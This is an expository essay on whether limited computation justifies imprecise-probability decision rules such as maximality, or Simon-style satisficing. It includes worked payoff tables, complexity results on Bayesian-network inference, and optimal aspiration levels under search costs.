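# Limited computation as a reason for imprecise or satisficing decision rules

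## Decision rules that can permit several options

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Under the standard rule, the agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a number to how good each outcome would be, then takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average. This rule permits only one option unless there is a tie, but looser rules can permit several. A satisficing agent takes the first option that meets a set standard. An agent that uses several probability distributions at once may find that different options are best under different distributions, and may then regard more than one as acceptable. A bounded agent, which lacks the time, memory or computing steps for the full calculation, seems to have an obvious motive for adopting a looser rule, but whether that motive justifies the rule is disputed.

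On 31 July 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni, a defender of imprecise probabilities, asked on the forum LessWrong why people reject them or reject maximality. Under maximality, an agent may take any option unless some alternative does better under every probability distribution in the agent's set. A commenter using the name Kaarel raised several objections, two of which bear on bounded agents. Kaarel said that limited computation was a large part of the appeal of a looser standard for acceptable choices, but that maximality, at least in a naive implementation, does nothing to ease that limit. Kaarel also objected that the rule divides uncertainty without a principle. The agent averages over some unknowns within each distribution and spreads others across the set, and the options the rule permits can depend on how the unknowns are divided.

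### Expected utility and options that an agent cannot rank

The standard rule needs two ingredients. A probability function p gives each possible state of the world s a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers summing to 1. A utility function u gives each option X a value u(X, s) in each state. The expected utility of X is the probability-weighted average of those values:

EU(X, p) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(X, s)

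The agent should take an option with the highest expected utility. If a bet yields 10 units of utility on heads and none on tails, and heads has probability 0.5, the bet has an expected utility of 5.

An agent with a single probability function p and a single utility function u can compare any two options, because each has one expected utility, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Decision theorists call this property completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) argues that rationality does not require it. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the entry quotes, says that an agent without a preference may be indifferent, having judged the options equally good, or undecided, having reached no judgment about how they compare.

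The usual way to distinguish a tie between two options from an inability to rank them is to improve one option slightly. If the two were tied, adding a penny to one makes the agent prefer it. If the agent could not rank them, the penny may change nothing. This insensitivity to small improvements is the standard mark of incomplete preferences. It is also the usual reply to behaviourists, who argue that the distinction makes no difference because the agent takes one option in the end and its choice reveals a preference.

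### From one distribution to a set

Incomplete preferences follow readily from imprecise probabilities. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of estimating the probability that global mean surface temperature will rise by more than four degrees by 2080. Even if 0.75 sounds about right, few people have evidence that would favor it over 0.75001 or 0.7497. The proposal is to replace the single distribution with a credal set, a set of probability functions that together represent the agent's uncertainty. The entry likens this set to a committee whose members each hold one complete probability function. The agent has reason to prefer X to Y if all the members agree that X has higher expected utility, but may have no preference at all if they disagree.

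Each option now has a range of expected utilities. Its lower expectation, L(X), is the smallest value of EU(X, p) over all p in K, and its upper expectation, U(X), is the largest. These ranges omit how the options' expected utilities vary together as p changes. For a coin of wholly unknown bias, heads and tails can each have any probability from 0 to 1, but the two sum to 1 in every distribution in K, and two separate intervals do not show that link. Some of the rules below use such links and others ignore them.

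Defenders of credal sets mostly attribute imprecision to limited evidence rather than limited computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of precise and imprecise probabilities agree that a single precise distribution is an idealisation, but disagree about what separates real agents from the ideal. Advocates of precise probabilities blame only a lack of computing power and self-knowledge, while advocates of imprecise ones hold that an agent lacking neither might still have no precise probability because its evidence is thin. The ideal agents in Weirich's *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* reflect instantly and without effort, yet they need not assign a precise probability to a proposition on which they have no evidence, since reflection cannot supply missing information. DiGiovanni's later essay *Should you go with your best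 guess* likewise defends indeterminate beliefs when the available information does not warrant a determinate estimate.

These arguments would apply to an agent with unlimited computing power, so an agent that wants a credal set because its computing power is limited needs a separate argument.

### The rules

When K has more than one member, "maximise expected utility" no longer specifies a single rule, and theorists have extended it in several ways. In the list below, X is the option being judged, Y is any alternative, and p is any distribution in K.

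- Maximality permits X unless some Y has EU(Y, p) > EU(X, p) for every p.

- E-admissibility permits X only if there is at least one p for which EU(X, p) ≥ EU(Y, p) for every Y.

- Interval dominance rejects X only if some Y has L(Y) > U(X), so that the worst expectation for Y is still above the best expectation for X.

- Maximin expected utility picks the option with the highest L(X).

- Minimax regret starts from the regret of X under p, which is the highest expected utility that any option has under p, minus EU(X, p). The rule finds the largest regret each option has anywhere in K and picks the option for which that figure is smallest.

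Maximality requires X to do at least as well as each alternative under some distribution, which may differ from one alternative to the next. E-admissibility requires a single distribution under which X does at least as well as every alternative.

Satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon brought into decision theory, does not require a credal set. The agent sets an aspiration level on whatever measure of value it uses, examines the options one at a time, and accepts the first that reaches that level, without considering the rest.

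If K contains only one distribution, lower and upper expectations coincide, and the five rules in the list all reduce to maximising expected utility. Satisficing does not, because the search can stop before it reaches the best option.

### Five options under each rule

Suppose an agent knows only that the probability p of an event H lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It has five options, with these payoffs in utility.

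| Option | Pays if H | Pays if not H | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10p | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| F | 9.5 | −0.5 | 10p − 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

Maximality permits A, B and C. It rules out D because A is worth at least 4 under every distribution, and it rules out F because A is worth 0.5 more than F whatever p is. It permits C because no single alternative is better under every distribution. A is better than C only when p is above 0.45, and B is better than C only when p is below 0.55.

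E-admissibility permits only A and B. Whatever p is, the better of A and B is worth at least 5, so C is not the best option under any distribution. Maximality also permits C, because C matches A at one end of the range and B at the other, though it never matches both at the same p.

Interval dominance permits A, B, C and F. It rejects D because D's payoff of 3 is less than the 4.5 that C guarantees. F has a lower payoff than A in both cases, but the rule still permits it because F's range of 3.5 to 5.5 overlaps with A's range of 4 to 6, and comparing the ranges does not account for the fact that the two payoffs rise and fall together. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, avoids such results by first removing every option for which some alternative has at least as high a payoff in every state and a higher payoff in at least one, a step that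 would remove F.

The screen removes only part of the difference between the rules. In Troffaes's example, the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, and another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails. The screen keeps the first bet because it pays more on heads. But the second bet has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of heads is below 0.75, as it is throughout the credal set. So maximality rejects the first bet, while interval dominance still permits it.

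Maximin expected utility selects C because it guarantees 4.5. Minimax regret also selects C. An agent that takes A loses 2 compared with the best option if p is 0.4, since B is then worth 6 and A only 4, and an agent that takes B loses the same amount if p is 0.6. The loss from taking C is never more than 1.5.

A satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it examines the options and on its aspiration level. If it uses p = 0.5, has an aspiration level of 4, and examines D and then F, it rejects D and accepts F, which it values at 4.5. It never learns that A would have yielded more in either case. With an aspiration level of 3, it would have accepted D.

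The table also shows insensitivity to small improvements. A is F with 0.5 added. F is better than B under some distributions in K and worse under others, and the same is true of A. A would have to gain more than 2 to beat B under every distribution. An agent with the precise probability 0.5 would be indifferent between A and B, so any bonus to one of them, however small, would make the agent prefer it.

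Troffaes proves that the sets of options these rules permit are nested in general. Every E-admissible option passes maximality, because an option that is best under some distribution cannot lose to an alternative under all of them. Every option that passes maximality also passes interval dominance, because if X does at least as well as Y under some p, the upper expectation of X cannot lie below the lower expectation of Y. An option that maximin picks also passes maximality, since an alternative that beat it under every distribution would have a higher lower expectation, but it may not be E-admissible, as with C. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility agree, because each option has only one alternative to match.

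When new information shrinks K, the set of options permitted under maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance can lose members but never gain any. Under maximin, an option that was ruled out can become permitted. For example, if the range for p narrows from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6, the option maximin permits changes from C to A.

So far the agent has had to take one of the options as it stands. Suppose that it can also toss a fair coin and let the result decide between A and B. Before the toss, this plan has an expected utility of

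½ × 10p + ½ × (10 − 10p) = 5

whatever p is. The uncertainty about H cancels out, and the plan is worth 0.5 more than C under every distribution. Maximality therefore rejects C once the coin is available. Maximin and minimax regret also abandon C, in favour of the toss, which has a lower expectation of 5 and a largest regret of 1. E-admissibility had rejected C already, and Troffaes shows why it is immune to this kind of surprise: an option that is best under some p is at least as good, under that p, as every ingredient of a random mix, and so at least as good as the mix.

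Troffaes argues for E-admissibility on the ground that maximality can permit an option that is worse than a lottery over other options. In his coin example, maximality permits a sure payment of 2.35, although a lottery that gives the agent one bet with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. If the agent can choose any such lottery, the two rules permit the same options. The argument is weaker if the agent cannot randomise or cannot commit to the lottery's result, because no single option on the original list beats the sure payment under every probability the agent allows.

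*A note against the maximality rule*, a reply to DiGiovanni's later essays, makes a different objection, that maximality depends only on the extremes of the credal set. This is true when there is one uncertain probability, as here, because expected utility is linear in p, so an option that beats another at 0.4 and at 0.6 also beats it everywhere in between. The note counts this as a loss of information that the set was supposed to preserve. E-admissibility does use the interior of the range. For example, an option worth 5.5 for sure would be best only when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, so an agent that checked only 0.4 and 0.6 would miss it.

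The note also suggests restating maximality as a principle of caution, where one chooses an action only if its worst plausible case is better than the best plausible case for any alternative. This is interval dominance, whereas maximality compares options under each distribution. A is better than F under every distribution, even though A's worst expectation, 4, is below F's best, 5.5. The mistake matters for the computational question because comparing ranges takes a different amount of work from comparing options distribution by distribution.

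### How complexity theory measures the work

All of these rules except satisficing specify which options are acceptable but not how the agent should find them. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that the expected utility principle specifies which acts to choose, given the agent's beliefs and desires, but does not require the agent to list its options and calculate. A habit or standing plan that reliably leads to the right acts satisfies the principle as well as a calculation would. The same holds for maximality. Whether a rule saves work therefore depends on the procedures an agent could use to comply with it. Computational complexity theory studies how much work such procedures need.

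The basic measure of computational difficulty is how the number of steps a procedure takes grows with the size of the problem. Schwarz gives an example in which the difficulty comes entirely from growth. An agent has opinions about 50 logically independent propositions, a number Schwarz calls absurdly small. Without simplifying assumptions, a full record of the agent's probabilities needs an entry for every combination of true and false, which is 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Each further proposition doubles the number.

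A procedure that takes n² steps on a problem of size n needs 2,500 steps when n is 50 and 10,000 when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps would keep a machine running a billion steps a second busy for about 13 days at size 50 and about 40 trillion years at size 100. Computer scientists therefore treat a problem as tractable if some procedure solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This boundary is rough. Mole (2025) notes in *Computational Complexity* that the official definition does not require the power to be small, so a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial although nobody could run it.

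Many problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Mole's example is a large jigsaw puzzle with no picture on it. Finding the arrangement may take a long search, but a look at the finished puzzle is enough to see whether the pieces fit. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that a fast method for any one of certain problems in NP would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Any problem with this property is NP-hard.

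Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, though they have no proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that P is smaller than NP as a conjecture that many regard as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. A proof that a problem is NP-hard is therefore a strong but not conclusive reason to expect that it has no fast general method.

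Mole lists basic problems of probabilistic inference among those known to be NP-hard. So an agent with one precise distribution faces a task that is intractable in general, even without credal sets. A looser rule helps a bounded agent only if following it takes less computation than that task.

Results of this kind usually describe the worst case, meaning the hardest instances of each size, because easy instances reveal little. One can always make a few instances trivial by solving them in advance and storing the answers in a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* adds that worst-case complexity is often a more reliable measure of difficulty than average-case complexity, unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Still, an agent may never meet the worst case. Mole observes that checking whether an arbitrary collection of sentences is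 consistent may be infeasible, while checking a collection small enough to hold in human working memory is easy.

Another of Mole's examples is Tetris. Researchers have proved that certain questions about the game, such as how many lines a player can complete with a given sequence of blocks, are hard in the worst case. The proof translates NP-hard logic problems into sequences of blocks that look nothing like the random ones players meet, so it does not show that playing well is hard in practice. But the result also shows that, in the worst case, any feasible method of estimating the number of lines is liable to arbitrarily large errors, so an agent cannot assume that accepting less than the best answer makes a problem easy.

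## Why a limited reasoner might want a coarse standard of acceptable choice

At least three arguments use limited computation to support a rule that can permit several options. One is that the ideal calculation is difficult, another is that close comparisons require computation, and a third is that a bounded agent often has not settled on exact probabilities. They need separate treatment because an objection can refute one without refuting another.

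### An ideal calculation that is out of reach

1. A decision rule can guide an agent only if the agent can work out, in the time it has, which options the rule permits.
2. To find the option with the highest expected utility, an agent must in general calculate probabilities that no bounded agent can calculate, either exactly or approximately.
3. It is easier to tell that an option is acceptable than to tell that it is best.
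4. So a bounded agent should look for an acceptable option instead of the best one.

Schwarz's 50 propositions have 1.1 quadrillion combinations, but this may not be enough to establish premise 2, because *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* goes on to describe simplifying assumptions that reduce how many numbers an agent has to store. For example, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that people are out on the street. An open window is therefore evidence that people are on the street, but not for someone who already knows that the weather is warm. An agent that uses this fact can store its opinions about the three propositions in five numbers instead of seven.

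Bayesian networks extend the method to any number of propositions. A network includes a diagram in which arrows run to each proposition from the ones it directly depends on. It also lists the probability of each proposition for every combination of truth values those propositions can take. If none of the 50 propositions depends directly on more than three others, the network needs at most 400 numbers.

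Probabilities can be hard to compute even when they are stored compactly. Inference in a Bayesian network means calculating the probability of some propositions given the known values of others, such as the probability of a disease given test results. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because a network can encode any satisfiability problem, which is the problem of determining whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true.

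To build the encoding, let a fair coin decide whether each of the formula's n variables is true. Then add propositions that combine the results in the way the formula does, ending with a proposition T that is true when the whole formula is true and false otherwise. All 2ⁿ assignments are equally probable, so

P(T) = (number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2ⁿ

An agent that can calculate P(T) can tell whether the formula is satisfiable by checking whether P(T) is above zero. A fast general method of inference would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly, and hence every problem in NP.

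Decisions seldom require exact probabilities, but Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that even approximating them is NP-hard in general. They considered two kinds of estimate of a probability p. An absolute approximation must lie within a fixed distance ε of p, and a relative approximation must lie between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Relative approximation is hard because the estimate must be zero when p is zero and positive when p is positive. In the encoding, even a very rough relative approximation of P(T) therefore reveals whether the formula is satisfiable.

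An absolute approximation of P(T) can miss the difference, because P(T) may be tiny. But suppose the agent instead estimates the probability that the first variable is true, given that T is true, with an error of less than one half. If the estimate is one half or more, the true probability is above zero, so if the formula is satisfiable, some satisfying assignment makes the variable true. If the estimate is lower, the same holds for an assignment that makes the variable false. The agent fixes the variable accordingly, moves on to the next, and ends with a complete assignment that it can quickly check. If the assignment fails the check, the formula has no solution. Huggins adds that randomised methods, which need to succeed only with high probability, face the same difficulty unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong.

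These are worst-case results, and researchers know a good deal about which networks are easy. One relevant feature is treewidth, which measures how far a network's diagram is from a simple branching tree. According to Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, exact inference is tractable when both treewidth and the number of values each variable can take are limited. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) examines whether any other feature of a diagram's shape could keep inference easy when treewidth is high, and shows that even for the most favourable shapes the work grows faster than any polynomial in the treewidth.

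The difficulty of inference depends on a network's probabilities as well as its shape. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result applies to networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins describes their fast randomised method for networks in which no outcome is vastly more probable under some conditions than under others. These networks contain no propositions that settle one another with near certainty, which the encoding of a formula requires.

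So premise 2 is true of arbitrary problems but may be false of the problems a particular agent meets. Premise 3, that acceptability is easier to recognise than optimality, is more doubtful. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, discusses the task of finding the most probable explanation of some observations, meaning the most probable assignment of true or false to each of a set of hypotheses, given those observations. This task is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. Finding an explanation with a probability of at least q is also NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1, so even an agent that would settle for a probability of 0.01 has no fast general method.

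Kwisthout and colleagues grant that approximate methods often run fast and perform well, but attribute this to restrictions on the problems that make the computation tractable. If the restriction is on treewidth, the exact task is tractable too. An agent that faces only such problems need not lower its standard, and on unrestricted problems, lowering it may not make the computation tractable.

### Comparisons that cost more than they gain

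1. Comparing two options closely takes time and effort that the agent could spend on something else.
2. The comparison can gain the agent no more than the difference in value between the options.
3. If the expected gain is smaller than the cost, the agent does better to stop and take either option.
4. So a bounded agent should use a standard that lets it stop with several options unranked.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the standard theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The theory's axioms require an agent to act on everything that follows logically from what it knows, and that includes the digit. Savage asked whether the theory could be changed to account for the cost of thinking. He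 suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it.

An exercise in Schwarz's book treats calculation as one more option. An agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down and work out which is better. Suppose one road is worth 12 and the other 10, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Taking either road at once has an expected utility of 11. Working out the answer first has an expected utility of 12 minus the utility lost by doing the work, so the agent should not calculate if that loss is more than 1.

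The conclusion does not follow from the premises, though they are hard to dispute. The agent decides to stop deliberating by calculating expected utility, counting the time and effort of further thought among the consequences. The calculation uses one probability distribution throughout, and the two roads come out exactly tied. An agent can therefore accept every premise and still maximise expected utility, with occasional ties between options.

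The statistician I. J. Good and Herbert Simon were among the first to draw attention to the resources that making a decision uses. According to the encyclopedia entry, neither gave up expected utility as the standard of rational choice in his early writings. Good observed that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply, so agents have an interest in reducing both. Simon defined an efficient choice as the one with the largest result for the resources available, which need not be the largest result overall.

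### No settled number to report

1. An agent's probability for a proposition is the weight it gives that proposition in the light of its evidence.
2. A bounded agent has often not thought about its evidence for long enough to settle on one number.
3. To report one number would then be to claim a judgment that the agent has not made, whereas a range describes its state accurately.
4. So a bounded agent should represent its uncertainty with a credal set and use a rule designed for credal sets, such as maximality.

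Schwarz asks for the probability of a nuclear war before 2100. Answers such as 0.31832 and 0.20993 seem wrong, because nobody's opinion is precise to five decimal places. A range from 0.2 to 0.5 seems closer to what people believe.

In *The Limits of Rationality*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1981) defended a related view by analogy with physics. He argued that measurements of an agent's probabilities and utilities are only approximate, so an agent that receives new information has to recalibrate its numbers as well as update them. He also held that no exact values exist, even in theory. This stronger claim supports imprecision, but not on the grounds of limited computation, because an agent with unlimited time would not find exact values either.

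An obvious difficulty is that a range has exact endpoints. An agent that has not worked out its probability to five decimal places has not worked out the endpoints of a range such as 0.2 to 0.5 that precisely either. Anthony DiGiovanni accepts a version of this point about his own credal sets. He thinks beliefs are vague and any exact boundary is partly arbitrary, but a set is still less arbitrary than a single number. Admitting this is more awkward for someone who objects to single numbers because they imply calculations the agent has not finished, since exact endpoints imply them too.

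A defender of precise probabilities can also treat the result of further thought as one more unknown. If the agent thinks longer reflection is equally likely to bring it to 0.2, 0.35 or 0.5, it can average the three and act on 0.35. Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, takes a similar approach and calls himself a "bounded Bayesian". He widens his error bars and expects his probabilities to vary widely over time, but stays within the standard framework. One can object that the agent has not settled the weights in this average either. Even so, the agent can act on 0.35 without claiming that longer thought would confirm it. Premise 3 is false if the agent can use a number as a working figure, as people often do.

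### Limits of evidence and limits of computation

DiGiovanni's own case for credal sets rests on what the evidence warrants, though it is easily confused with the argument about unsettled numbers. He denies that he is describing unfinished thinking, in which a range marks where the agent's final number will probably fall. He also denies that his point is about environments more complex than the agent, which are the concern of a theory called infra-Bayesianism. He says defenders of precise probabilities already accept that bounded agents cannot always produce precise estimates.

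An appendix to his essay, written mostly by Jesse Clifton, considers agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs and calculate expected utilities instantly. It uses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes. An agent knows only that the sides are between 0 and 1 unit long. If it spreads its probability evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that a cube's side is no longer than ½ is ½. If it spreads its probability evenly over the possible areas of a face instead, the probability is ¼, and over volumes it is ⅛. Even with all its computing power, the agent cannot determine by calculation which quantity to use.

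One way to tell the two kinds of imprecision apart is to imagine giving the agent unlimited time and memory. A range that reflects unfinished computation would shrink to a single number, while one that reflects thin evidence would stay the same. An agent can have both kinds at once. If longer thought would narrow a range of 0.2–0.5 to 0.3–0.4 and no further, limited computation explains only the part that thought would remove.

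A defender of the computational argument must prove both that a lack of computing power prevents a single answer and that the coarser rule reduces the computation needed. DiGiovanni does not have to prove the second claim. If the evidence warrants a credal set, the agent should have one even if it makes every decision harder, so a proof that maximality takes a lot of computation to apply would not refute him. Kaarel's complaint that the rule does not ease computational limits counts only against people who wanted the rule for that purpose.

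### A criterion of right choice and a procedure for choosing

A criterion of right choice specifies which acts are right, while a procedure is a way of arriving at an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses arithmetic to illustrate how widely the two can differ. Peano's axioms, a short list of principles from which the truths about whole numbers follow, set the standard for correct addition, but nobody recommends them as a way of teaching children to add.

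Schwarz treats expected utility as a criterion that agents can meet without calculation, by using habits and plans as procedures. For example, someone who has decided to go to the shop is motivated to carry out the decision and somewhat averse to overturning it. Going to the shop will then reliably maximise expected utility without more thought, unless the person gets surprising news or their values change. An agent that values obeying orders or imitating its peers can choose with equally little calculation.

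This reply partly answers the argument from the difficulty of the ideal calculation. It removes premise 1, since a criterion can be correct even if an agent cannot always apply it, just as a sum has a correct answer that some people cannot find. But Schwarz also suggests that strategies that need little computation may be efficient techniques for maximising expected utility, and this cannot be true in general. Suppose that, for the earlier formula with n variables, an agent can choose either a bet that pays 1 if T is true or a sure payment of half of 1/2ⁿ. If the formula is satisfiable, the bet is worth at least 1/2ⁿ and is the better option. If not, the bet is worth nothing and the sure payment is better. An agent whose habits always led it to the better option would be solving satisfiability problems, however little it seemed to calculate, and NP-hardness limits every procedure for doing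 that, including instinct.

Schwarz's book contains a simpler case. Someone offers £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and allows ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the agent knows, so an ideal agent would give it at once, but no ordinary habit produces it. Habits work for brushing one's teeth because the situation recurs and the right act is usually the same. Valuing obedience can make choices easier, but an agent that cares only about where it ends up would have to change its aims to benefit.

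A bounded agent needs procedures that sometimes miss the best option, so it has good reason to stop searching early or use a rule of thumb. But this does not yet show that every option such a procedure might select is right. If expected utility remains the criterion, an agent that stops early and takes the worse of two options has made a mistake, though an excusable one.

The argument from the effort of comparing options doesn't challenge expected utility theory, since stopping maximises expected utility whenever further thought would take more effort than it is worth. The argument from unsettled numbers is stronger. The expected utility principle selects acts given the agent's beliefs, and if those beliefs do not include a single probability function, the formula cannot be applied. A more efficient procedure would not supply the missing function. Some theorists would answer that an agent's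 probabilities are whatever numbers fit its preferences. But Schwarz observes that preferences may be incomplete too, and that one might require only that the agent could fill the gaps consistently. The agent is then represented by a set of probability and utility functions.

The distinction also creates a problem for defenders of coarse rules. An agent can satisfy maximality by habit too, but then the habit reduces the computation, and an expected utility maximiser could have had the same habit. A coarse criterion permits more options, so a crude procedure will select a permitted one more often. This helps only if the additional options really are acceptable, and the difficulty of meeting a stricter standard doesn't show that they are.

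### The egg and the album

In the exchange with DiGiovanni, Kaarel described a case that people use to argue for gaps in preference. Someone is moving to another country and can take either a Fabergé egg or a wedding album. Each is precious in a different way, and the owner struggles to compare them, so it seems fine to toss a coin. The owner then remembers that there are ten dollars inside the egg, and tossing a coin still seems fine.

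This insensitivity to a small improvement is usually taken to show a gap in preference, which a set of utility functions can represent. Suppose the egg's value minus the album's ranges from −$1,000 to $1,000 across the set. Adding the ten dollars shifts the range to −$990 to $1,010, which still includes values above and below zero, so neither option is better under every function.

Kaarel proposed that someone who roughly maximises expected utility might behave in the same way. Such a person could adopt a policy of choosing at random whenever two things are hard to compare, because the policy does well once the effort of deliberating is counted. Kaarel added that randomising may be especially good for someone who values each further item of one kind less than the one before. Over many choices, a fixed habit could leave that person with too much of one kind, while randomising would tend to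 produce a mixture.

Once the owner has remembered the money, though, the effort of thinking no longer explains this toss. Suppose the owner believes that longer thought would be equally likely to favour the egg or the album, and by similar margins. Then taking the egg gains ten dollars and tossing the coin gains five on average, which the owner can see without thinking further about the album. Kaarel's reading therefore has to rest on the policy as a whole. An owner who does not reopen a decision for every small addition loses five dollars on average here, but avoids a lot of reconsidering elsewhere.

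A larger sum would help separate the two readings. With $500 in the egg, the range runs from −$500 to $1,500, so the owner with a gap in preference still cannot rank the options. An owner who follows Kaarel's policy would give up $250 on average by tossing the coin, and should make an exception. Time to think would also help separate them. In Schwarz's example, a person choosing between losing their hearing and losing the ability to walk may have no clear preference even after considerable reflection, and an added £10 may make no difference.

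A lack of reflection does not explain the gap well if more reflection would not close it. If reflection would close the gap but is not worth the effort, Kaarel's policy explains the use of the coin without a coarser standard of right choice. But the policy requires the owner to estimate what further thought would gain, and an owner with no settled value for the egg or the album may have no settled estimate of that either.

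## Satisficing: when stopping at good enough saves work

An agent that follows Kaarel's policy needs some estimate of how much it would gain from further thought. Herbert Simon designed satisficing for agents that have no such estimate. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that he knew of no evidence that people perform the standard model's computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed that they ask only whether an option is satisfactory.

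### Simon's rule

One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. The rule works as follows.

1. The seller sets an aspiration level, such as a price of $15,000.
2. Offers arrive in sequence, and the seller compares each one with the level.
3. The seller accepts the first offer that reaches the level and stops looking.
4. The level moves with experience. It rises if satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find.

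The rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, although any seller would prefer the larger one. Simon replied that if the seller has to answer one offer before the next arrives, the seller never chooses between the two and can only accept the current offer or wait. He also replied that if extra money matters little to the seller above a certain price, a scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, approximates the seller's preferences fairly well. The second reply is weaker, because a seller with both offers can lose $9,000 by treating them as equal and saves almost no effort.

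Chess players have all their options available at once, but too many to examine. Simon suggested that a player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's possible replies, and tries another move if one of those replies prevents that outcome. He tested this procedure on two positions from the middle of a game. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each side, but he had to examine fewer than 100 in each position. He added that how much work the procedure saves depends on how many of the really won positions in chess are also clearly won.

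The first three steps don't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. Simon used the fourth step to deal with both problems. Over a series of choices, the agent lowers its level after failures until some option meets it, and raises it after successes until few options do. An agent can also respond to failure by searching for options it had not considered. Simon called an agent more persistent the more it searches instead of lowering its level.

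The rule also works for agents who cannot weigh their aims against each other. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness can set a level for each and take the first job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. The economist Reinhard Selten later developed this into a theory of aspiration adaptation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the agent raises or lowers the level for each goal according to what is feasible. Two jobs that meet every level may remain unranked, like the egg and the album, and the agent then takes whichever turns up first.

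Simon published a companion paper in 1956 on how the rule depends on the agent's surroundings. His later summary, which Collins quotes in *Simon’s Models of My Life*, was that simple choice mechanisms could keep an organism alive while it searched a maze for several things it needed, even though it had no common measure for comparing them. As an invented example, suppose one point in 10,000 has food, each move brings 1,000 new points into view, and the organism can make 100 moves without eating. If it wanders at random and heads for the first food it sees, its chance of seeing none in time is about 1 in 22,000. If only one point in ten million has food, that chance rises to 99%.

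### The best level when every look has a cost

If looking has a fixed cost and the agent knows how values are distributed, the best level can be calculated. Suppose that each look costs c, that each option's value x is an independent draw from a known distribution, and that the agent can go on looking for as long as it likes. Let a be the value of the best option it has found so far. One more look helps only if x is greater than a, and then it gains x − a. So the agent should look again if

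E[max(x − a, 0)] > c

where E stands for the average over the distribution. The left side falls as a rises, because a better option is harder to beat. The best level is therefore the value of a at which the expected gain from one more look equals c. The agent does not need to consider longer plans, because once one more look is not worth its cost, no later look will be either.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next option beats a with probability 1 − a, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, so the best level satisfies

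(1 − a)² / 2 = c

When c = 0.02, (1 − a)² = 0.04, so a = 0.8. One option in five reaches this level, so the agent looks at five on average, which subtracts 0.1 from the value of the option it accepts. That option is worth between 0.8 and 1, or 0.9 on average, so the average net value is 0.8. The net value equals the level because an agent that has found an option worth exactly 0.8 should be indifferent between taking it and continuing to search.

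An agent that always looked at 100 options would find one worth about 0.99 but lose 2 by searching, so it would do better to skip the search and take nothing. An agent that commits in advance to six looks, the best fixed number, nets only 0.74, because it keeps searching after finding a good option early and has to stop after six even if all of them were poor.

The table gives the results for other levels when c is 0.02.

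| Level | Mean number of looks | Mean value accepted | Mean cost of looking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

An agent that is unsure where to set its aspiration level has some reason to set it low. Setting it somewhat too low does little harm, but setting it too high can lead the agent to put more effort into searching than the best option is worth.

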